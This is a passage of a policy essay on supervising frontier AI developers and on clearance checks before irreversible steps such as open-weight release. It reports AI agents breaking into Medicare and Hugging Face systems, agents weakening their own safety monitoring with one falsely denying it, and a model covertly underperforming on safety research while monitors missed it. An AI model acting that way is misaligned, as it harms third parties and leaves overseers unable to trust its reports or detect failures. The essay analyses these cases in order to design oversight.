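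Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes what happened next, using documents that the Australian government gave to parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. OpenAI did not tell anyone in Australia until 10 September, 29 days later, when it emailed an address that the public uses to report security problems to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Staff saw the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

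The process took 92 days, and noticing took well over half of that time. OpenAI then took too long to decide to tell the agency, and the government was slow to pass the message on. *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) reports Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's complaint about the delay.

Australia had no supervisors inside OpenAI, so the breach is better evidence about the company's own monitoring and reporting than about public supervision. Supervisors with access to OpenAI's incident records might have eliminated most of the 29 days. They could also have called the right person in Canberra instead of writing to a public inbox. But they couldn't have shortened the first 54 days much if they relied on the same monitoring as the company.

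Even an immediate report would have come too late to prevent the break-in, which was over in about an hour. The damage was small, but it could have been irreversible if the agent had copied and published patients' records. To prevent that, somebody would have had to limit the agent before it started its task, by restricting its internet access or making it wait for approval before it tried to enter other people's systems. Supervisors could require such limits. A release gate would not have helped, because the agent was being used internally.

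### When the monitoring itself fails

Supervisors who can't read most of a developer's logs depend on automatic monitors to notice problems. On 20 October 2026, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI thought the cause might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. None of the 44 earlier incidents on METR's list involved an agent taking effective steps to disable a monitor.

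A weakened monitor makes supervisors slower to notice every other problem, whether or not the agents meant harm when they weakened it. Supervisors may not realise this is happening, because a lack of alarms could also mean that the agents are behaving well. Developers can reduce this risk by running monitors on separate systems that agents have no permission to change, and by setting off an alarm whenever a monitor is changed. Supervisors could receive that alarm directly instead of waiting for the company to tell them.

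*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, which OpenAI published on 4 November, reported that the company's GPT-6 Astra model sometimes did worse work on safety research without saying so. On matched programming tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when the researchers described the work as safety research, and about 16% when they described it as AI capabilities research. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no difference. OpenAI's monitors missed most of Astra's underperformance.

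A monitor can look for forbidden actions, but a model that gives up on a good approach looks much like one that tried and failed. OpenAI's comparison revealed a gap in the model's behavior by giving it equivalent work under two descriptions. Supervisors could repeat such comparisons, but they would need a lot of testing. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 10% and 16%, at the usual standard of statistical significance, would require about 490 test items under each description if the results were independent.

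The drop accompanied the model's ethical doubts about the work. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, so the results don't show that Astra was trying to undermine safety in general. But developers increasingly use models to build and test their safeguards, and if a model quietly does this work badly, the next set of monitors may be worse.

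OpenAI found and published both problems itself, which counts in its favour. It published the November finding about two months after launching Astra. Reviewers at a release gate who relied on the same monitors would probably also have missed the behaviour, though they might have found it by running the same comparison.

### Capture

Officials are captured when they serve the interests of the companies they oversee instead of the public. Some hope for a well-paid job there. Others spend so much time with the companies' staff that they come to see things the same way. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* accepts that supervisors hold real power, sometimes with limited accountability. Much of their work is also confidential, so outsiders may not notice if supervisors become too lenient.

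Wills lists several remedies from banking, including moving supervisors to a different company at least every five years. When Silicon Valley Bank's whole supervisory team changed at once, the new supervisors took a long time to make their first assessments. An agency supervising AI companies could avoid such a delay by staggering the moves. With a team of 20 and a five-year limit, four people would leave each year and the other 16 would still know the company well.

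Wills also suggests a cooling-off period of several years before a supervisor may work for a company they have supervised. This may make it harder to recruit good people, because there are few frontier developers and they pay well. A supervisor who couldn't join any of them might have to leave the field for a while. Governments could pay former supervisors during that time, which would cost a lot per person but would be worth it to protect the team's independence.

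Another remedy is to compare several companies on the same question, which bank supervisors call a horizontal examination. Suppose supervisors plant the same 50 examples of bad behaviour in the logs of three AI developers, and the developers' monitors flag 45, 44 and 28 of them. Supervisors can see that the third company needs attention without agreeing on an ideal score, and even one friendly to the company would find it hard to explain away the result. The ranking of reactors that led to the discovery at Davis-Besse worked similarly. But comparisons can't reveal a mistake that every company makes, such as the nuclear industry's belief that plants would find leaks early.

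Someone also has to check the supervisors. Staff at the Federal Reserve's headquarters helped supervise large banks and also graded the regional office that did most of that supervision. In 2022, months before Silicon Valley Bank failed, they gave that office's supervision of large banks their highest rating. In its review, the Federal Reserve recognises this double role as a possible conflict of interest. Reviews by other organisations, which are on Wills's list, would have avoided this conflict.

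Capture is probably a bigger problem for supervision than for a release gate, because a supervisor makes hundreds of small decisions in private conversations. Reviewers at a gate can also be captured, since they might want the same jobs, but they make one formal decision about each model and can publish the reasons.

### The company's own information

Silicon Valley Bank changed some of the assumptions in its risk calculations, which made its risks look smaller without removing them. At Davis-Besse, FirstEnergy's records indicated that workers had cleaned the reactor lid in 2000, although they hadn't finished the job. Supervisors in both cases had wide access but learned most of what they knew from the company they supervised.

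AI supervisors would have the same problem, because the developer runs the tests, keeps the logs and decides what counts as an incident. Supervisors can rely less on the developer by taking some data directly from its systems, repeating a sample of its tests, and speaking to engineers without their managers present. The law could also require developers to report any serious incident to a named official, who can respond at any hour, within, say, three days of finding it. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare breach by about 15 August.

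A release gate depends on the company's information at least as much as ongoing supervision does. Reviewers who see a model for a few weeks have fewer chances to catch an inconsistency than supervisors who have followed it since training began. This dependence is a reason to give officials better access under either arrangement.

### Skills and staff

The Davis-Besse inspectors were in the right place but lacked the necessary knowledge. The NRC also had trouble filling posts. Its regional office had no senior engineer responsible for the plant for most of a year from June 1997, and again from September 1999 to May 2000. At Silicon Valley Bank, many of the early examiners normally worked on smaller banks and may have lacked experience with such a complex one. The new team was supposed to have 20 people but had only 15 at the end of 2022.

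AI supervisors would probably struggle more, because the skills are scarce and the subject changes every few months. A central group of specialists could help every team interpret unusual signs, and all supervisors could get alerts when one developer finds a new kind of failure. The alerts would have to be short. NRC staff at Davis-Besse had little time for technical reports because they were so long and detailed.

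The supervisor should also build a team before a developer becomes dangerous. The Federal Reserve hired most of its new team for Silicon Valley Bank after the bank had passed $100 billion in assets, partly because senior officials didn't want staff to apply the stricter standards early. A fast-growing AI company could reach the frontier with a single training run, so a supervisor who started hiring then might be a year late.

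A gate needs many of the same specialists, but for shorter periods. If reviewers can't recognise a dangerous result, they will clear the model, just as the inspectors at Davis-Besse thought the rust was harmless. But if there are too few reviewers, at least the models they haven't examined are not released.

### Slow decisions under a gate

The main advantage of a gate in these examples is that officials don't have to hurry. Under ordinary supervision, Silicon Valley Bank kept growing during officials' long search for evidence. If the bank had needed their approval in advance, that search would have held back its growth.

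But companies can also pressure officials who can refuse them. FirstEnergy had to justify running Davis-Besse beyond December 2001, and the NRC still gave it about six more weeks, despite having already drafted a shutdown order. An AI developer with a launch date, impatient customers and a competitor close behind would probably argue at least as hard. Officials could resist more easily if they had decided in advance which test results would rule out a release. GAO recommended that the NRC write guidance for its shutdown decisions, but the NRC disagreed.

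A gate might even slow down the supervisors who work alongside it. Officials supervising Silicon Valley Bank hesitated to give it a bad rating soon after colleagues had given it a good one, and AI supervisors might similarly hesitate to withdraw a model that their own agency had recently cleared. The agency could make withdrawal easier by listing, in each clearance, the discoveries that would suspend it. If a supervisor then made one of those discoveries, nobody would have to admit that the original decision had been wrong.

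## Giving supervisors the power to stop a model

A law could put frontier developers under continuous supervision and also require them to get clearance from officials before taking the few irreversible steps. Developers could do most of their work without waiting for approval.

For each step, lawmakers would have to settle what triggers the check, what evidence the developer must provide, who decides, and what happens if officials miss the deadline. A reasonable rule is that, after a missed deadline, the developer may take the step only if officials could reverse it later.

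### Five places to stop

The table applies this rule across a model's life, with illustrative deadlines. The "separate panel" consists of officials who have never supervised the developer.

| Step | Trigger | Evidence | Who decides | If the deadline passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a large training run | The run exceeds a set amount of computing power, or the developer expects a more capable model than its last one | A forecast of the model's abilities, a test plan and a security inspection | Supervisors, within 30 days | Training may start if the developer has passed the security inspection |
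| First internal use | The model gets access to real work or real computer systems | Tests of the model's abilities and alignment, and a list of who may use it | Supervisors, within 7 days | A small group may use it, without internet access |
| Wider internal use | The developer wants to lift those limits, or use the model for AI research | Incident records from the limited use, and tests of the monitors | Supervisors, within 14 days | The limits stay |
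| Hosted release | Anyone outside the company gets access | Final tests, attacks on the filters and records of internal use | Supervisors, or the separate panel if the model is near a danger threshold, within 30 days | A small release may start, unless the model is near a danger threshold |
| Open-weight release | The weights leave the developer's control | Worst-case training tests and records of how the developer filtered its data | The separate panel, within 60 days | The weights stay private |

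Starting a training run harms nobody by itself, and the developer can end the run or delete the resulting model, so the run doesn't need to wait for slow officials. But because the model could be stolen, the security inspection has to happen before the run starts, regardless of the deadline.

Choosing what should trigger a check is harder. A threshold based only on computing power would miss small but capable models like o1-mini. A forecast of the model's capabilities is more relevant, but a developer could avoid the check by forecasting too low. Using both triggers would help, and supervisors could also suspend a training run if early test results were far above the forecast.

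Some people would use this check to slow AI development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when developers create AI above a specified level of capability, either in one country or worldwide. Stopping a model's release can't do this, because the model already exists. To pace development, lawmakers would have to keep training from starting when a deadline is missed, and delays by officials would then hurt developers much more.

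A company could escape the check on first internal use by calling everything it does with a model "testing". A better trigger for the check is what the model can access, such as the company's code or other people's data. Tests need limits too, since the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems were being tested at the time. Supervisors could inspect the test environment and the security of the weights before training starts.

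When the developer asks to lift the limits, supervisors will have records of the model doing real work, which are harder to get before any internal use. They can also lift the limits one at a time. For example, they might allow agents to use the internet in May but never allow them to change the software that monitors them.

The check on hosted release has to cover release to chosen partners as well as to the public. A small release after a missed deadline is tolerable for most models, because the developer can still switch the model off, but not for a model that might supply the missing step for a biological weapon. For the same reason, loosening such a model's biology filters should need clearance, though most other updates shouldn't.

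The open-weight check would have to apply to every developer, including those too small to have their own supervisors. Developers could release models far below a fixed limit on dangerous abilities after a short notice, which would spare most small developers a full review. Sharing weights with outside researchers should count as a release, since LLaMA leaked that way.

All five checks depend on tests and danger thresholds that are still weak. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes OpenAI's proposed regime on this point. The proposal is detailed about preemption (stopping states from making their own laws) but much less so about how to measure risk, where to set thresholds and who should do the assessing. Until these are settled, officials will often have to decide with little evidence. They can correct most mistakes about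 limited internal use, but they would have to refuse the open release of some models that are probably harmless.

### What officials could see and stop in December 2026

Four existing arrangements in the United States and Europe cover parts of this design.

| | Who sees what, and when | Who can stop what |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The public sees a safety framework, and a report on each new model by the time of deployment. A state office gets summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months, and reports of critical incidents within 15 days | No official can halt anything under this law. The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation |
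| EU AI Act and code of practice | The EU's AI Office hears about a model within two weeks of the developer learning that its training will pass 10²⁵ calculations. Developers that signed the code normally send a risk report by the time of release | The European Commission can tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model on the EU market, and fine it for refusing |
| US voluntary framework | Government testers get up to 30 days with a participating developer's model before its trusted partners do | Nobody, under the framework itself |
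| White House accord | Outside evaluators and independent board members are to oversee each company | The companies themselves |

The California Legislature's *SB 53*, which took effect in January 2026, is unusual in covering developers' internal use of their own frontier models. It requires a large developer to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use. According to PolicyRisk's guide, *California SB 53*, the summaries are due every three months or on another schedule fixed in writing. With quarterly reports, a problem would be about six weeks old on average when the office first read about it. Reports with that delay are useful for writing better rules, but they come much too late to stop a theft or an agent's break-in.

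Developers must report incidents sooner, within 15 days of discovery or less if people are in imminent danger, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025). But the law counts a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer may not have to report a stolen model until someone is hurt. California officials may pass the reports they receive to the federal government, which, unlike California, has some means of stopping a model.

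SB 53 also doesn't define how safe is safe enough. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, points out in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that a company could publish a framework admitting that it does almost nothing about these risks. The company could also drop a commitment just by publishing a new policy.

A Carnegie Endowment study, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), defends California's SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for later rules. The law lets companies design their own safeguards, requires them to disclose what they find, and allows officials to check their claims. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks. Ziosi still wants California to build up independent testing and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The study makes a good case for SB 53 as a first step, but not for relying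 on it against irreversible harms, because collecting evidence doesn't stop them.

The EU has stronger powers. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand documents and evaluate a model itself. Under the code of practice, developers should submit an initial report within five days of a serious security breach, including a theft of model weights, even if no one was hurt.

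But these powers mainly cover models that a developer has put on the EU market, and the Act exempts most research and testing before a model goes on sale. If an American company used a model only inside its offices in San Francisco, the Commission would have little authority over it.

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the White House finished its voluntary framework by the August deadline. The tests measure hacking ability, so a model could pass them and still be able to help someone make a pathogen. In September, ARI (2026) and its allies wrote to President Trump asking for the framework to be made public. If the tests and thresholds stay secret, outsiders can't tell whether a developer released a model against the testers' advice.

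In June, the US government stopped two models through an export order against Anthropic. The order was based on trade law, so officials have one blunt way to stop a model but no procedure designed for doing so.

The White House accord of 29 September relies on companies to restrain themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page document, which Trump called "morally binding". In it, the companies promise "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and there is a vague reference to future laws. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start". An independent board might well stop a dangerous release, but nobody outside the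 company could force it to.

None of these arrangements requires a developer to get an official's consent before publishing weights, although that is the hardest step to undo. They also give officials no clear authority to stop a developer from using an unreleased model internally.

### Proposals for stronger powers

Wills would let supervisors prohibit, delay, modify or undo a deployment, but all four powers work only if officials decide in time to use them. Requiring clearance for open weights would close this gap and change little else in Wills's plan.

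In Britain, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has separated these powers more clearly. Its report *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, identifies ten gaps in British AI policy and makes recommendations on each. It lists controls on internal use, the power to restrict or halt deployment, and safeguards for irreversible release as separate items.

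Lawmakers could easily fill one of these gaps and assume they had filled the others. A minister with the power to halt a deployment might still have no say over what a company does with an unreleased model, and might learn of an open-weight release only after the upload. The committee also notes that the UK's AI Security Institute isn't a regulator. The institute relies on voluntary cooperation, which doesn't guarantee that it will see a model before release or that anyone will act when it disagrees with a company about safety.

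The British government has sent mixed signals about such powers. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene. He also wanted independent experts to check developers' work, possibly from inside the companies, according to a transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. But six days later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring independent tests. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports the argument that American and Chinese companies develop most frontier models, so a British law might only deprive Britain of access to them, including for its own defence.

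The day before Reynolds spoke, Blaise Metreweli, the head of the intelligence service MI6, had called for independent researchers to get access to advanced models, including open-weight ones, before release. The government would prefer an international agreement, which it hopes to negotiate when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

Reynolds's objection is serious for a country with no frontier developer of its own. A company can leave Britain out of a launch, and weights published elsewhere will reach British users anyway. Britain could reduce the first problem by accepting evidence that a developer has already given to American or European officials. The objection is much weaker in the United States, where a developer would have to give up its home market to avoid the rules.

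The British government is also seeking narrower powers. In October it proposed a clause in a cybersecurity bill that would let officials inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and require them to test their models, according to Smith (2026) in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. The clause could apply to a developer if, for example, an energy company used its model. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the change as a way to learn from AI security incidents and prevent repeats, with rules to follow. So the powers might be broad or quite modest.

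Amodei's November proposals would regulate more of a developer's internal work than the rules on release that Amodei called for in June. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) suggests a law covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and the overall pace of frontier development. The speed limit is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without needing people.

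Anthropic has started to apply the speed limit to itself. It will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help develop the next one. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

How much research a company loses by waiting to use a new model depends on how much the model speeds up research. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company finishes a model every 120 days, and that each one makes its research 20% faster than the last. Waiting 14 days would reduce the company's research output by about 2%, because it would use the older model for an extra 14 days in every 120. Waiting 60 days would reduce output by about 8%, and waiting 90 days by about 12.5%. Anthropic can probably accept the 14-day wait by itself, but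 it would be reluctant to adopt the longer ones unless its competitors had to as well.

A fixed wait is weaker than a clearance requirement because it ends on its own, even if testers have found something alarming. Fourteen days would still be a big improvement on the three that Apollo Research had with GPT-6 Astra, and supervisors could use the time for the check on wider internal use. But the wait applies only to research on better models, so it wouldn't by itself stop an agent with another task from breaking into somebody's computers on its first day.

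Amodei has also changed his position on state laws. In June, he accepted that a federal law could override state rules on the specific safety matters it covered. By November, he wanted any federal law to be mainly a minimum that states could exceed, and developers to remain liable for harm even if they complied with it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points but considers even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate".

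State laws matter for supervision because SB 53 is the main source of official reports on internal use in the United States. The federal government has been hostile to separate state rules. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists among the president's achievements a December 2025 order to protect AI companies from the cost of varying state laws. If a weak federal law replaced SB 53, officials could know less than they do now.

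### Would five checks take too long?

With the deadlines suggested above, the first four checks would add 81 days if everyone stopped work during each one. They needn't, because supervisors would already have much of the evidence. A developer could apply to start training while it was still preparing the data, and apply for a hosted release while its staff were using the model. The two 30-day reviews might then add no delay. The two checks on internal use would still take 21 days, but a small group could work with the model for 14 of them.

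Delays could still be longer in practice if officials kept asking for more evidence and restarting the deadline. The law could limit each check to one extension and require the agency to publish how often it missed its deadlines.

Smith argues that regulation already delays access to AI, citing research by GovAI, a policy institute. GovAI found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. These figures are weak evidence against a clearance requirement. The UK had no dedicated law on frontier AI safety, so such a law can't explain its 7%. The AI Act may explain some of the EU's extra four percentage points, but so may other European laws.

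### Officials who have already said yes

Supervisors who have watched a model for months and approved each earlier stage may find it hard to refuse the last stage. Refusal could look like an admission that they should have acted earlier. This can happen to honest officials who want nothing from the company, so remedies for regulatory capture won't necessarily prevent it.

The separate panel is meant to deal with this. Suppose supervisors fail to recognise 20 dangerous models out of 100. If the same team also made the final decision, it would probably clear nearly all 20, but a panel that recognised 8 of them would reduce the number to 12. The panel would have little chance of doing so without seeing the original test results and incident records. It should also write down a provisional view before it reads the supervisors' recommendation.

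A panel like this would know less about the company and take longer to decide, so the design uses it only for open weights and for hosted models near a danger threshold. Supervisors should also state what each earlier clearance covers. If they have approved a model only for 50 employees without internet access, they can still consistently refuse to let the developer publish the model's weights.

### Too much power for the state

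A government that can stop a model might use that power against a company it dislikes, or to help a rival. Anthropic complained that the June order gave no details of the security concern, and American officials have reportedly begun to choose which companies get early access to models. *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (Martin, 2026) describes proposed British powers to order companies in critical sectors to stop using a technology supplier. Ministers wouldn't have to name the supplier in public or send it a copy of the order, and they could forbid the company receiving the order from discussing it.

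A law that lets the government halt a frontier model should limit that power to a short list of severe harms. It should also give the developer written reasons and a quick appeal to a court, since a company can hardly challenge an order it doesn't know about. The government could keep technical details secret, but it should announce every halt.

Supervisors would still need to act before a court could hear the case, so emergency halts should expire unless a judge extends them. A halt has to last long enough for an investigation. In the earlier example of a planned open-weight release, officials needed 22 days to respond, so a halt of 14 days would be too short and one of 30 days would be about right. The power to stop a model also shouldn't include the power to choose its customers, because choosing customers makes favouritism much easier.

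These limits wouldn't fully protect companies from a government determined to abuse its powers, since judges often defer to officials on national security. But the June order shows that governments can already stop models with laws written for other purposes. A narrow law with a proper appeal could leave developers better off, if it also barred officials from using export controls to get around it.

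### Moving or hiding the work

Developers might try to avoid strict rules by training models abroad, splitting work between companies or misdescribing what they are doing. An American law could apply to American developers wherever their computers are, and to foreign developers that want to sell in the United States. Data centres could report very large training runs. Employees are likely to know about hidden work, so whistleblower protection, another of the ten gaps on the British committee's list, would make concealment riskier.

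None of this would affect a foreign developer that didn't need the American market. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and the US lead over China is far too short for America to do this alone. Lifland therefore wants a pause in AI research and an attempt to negotiate an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, but does support coordination with China, and welcomed a new hotline between the two governments for reporting incidents.

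Lifland's argument is a good reason not to expect too much from domestic rules, but a weaker reason to do without them. A check on American developers would still reduce thefts, accidents and dangerous open-weight releases at some of the most advanced companies, even if it did not prevent a release in Beijing.

A company can hide information more easily than it can move a data centre. SB 53 requires developers to summarise any assessments they make of internal risk, so a company that looks less closely has less to report. Supervisors could prevent this by requiring specific tests at each check and repeating some themselves. The law should also punish a company much more for concealing a bad result than for reporting one, because supervisors will often depend on the company's staff to tell them when something has gone wrong.
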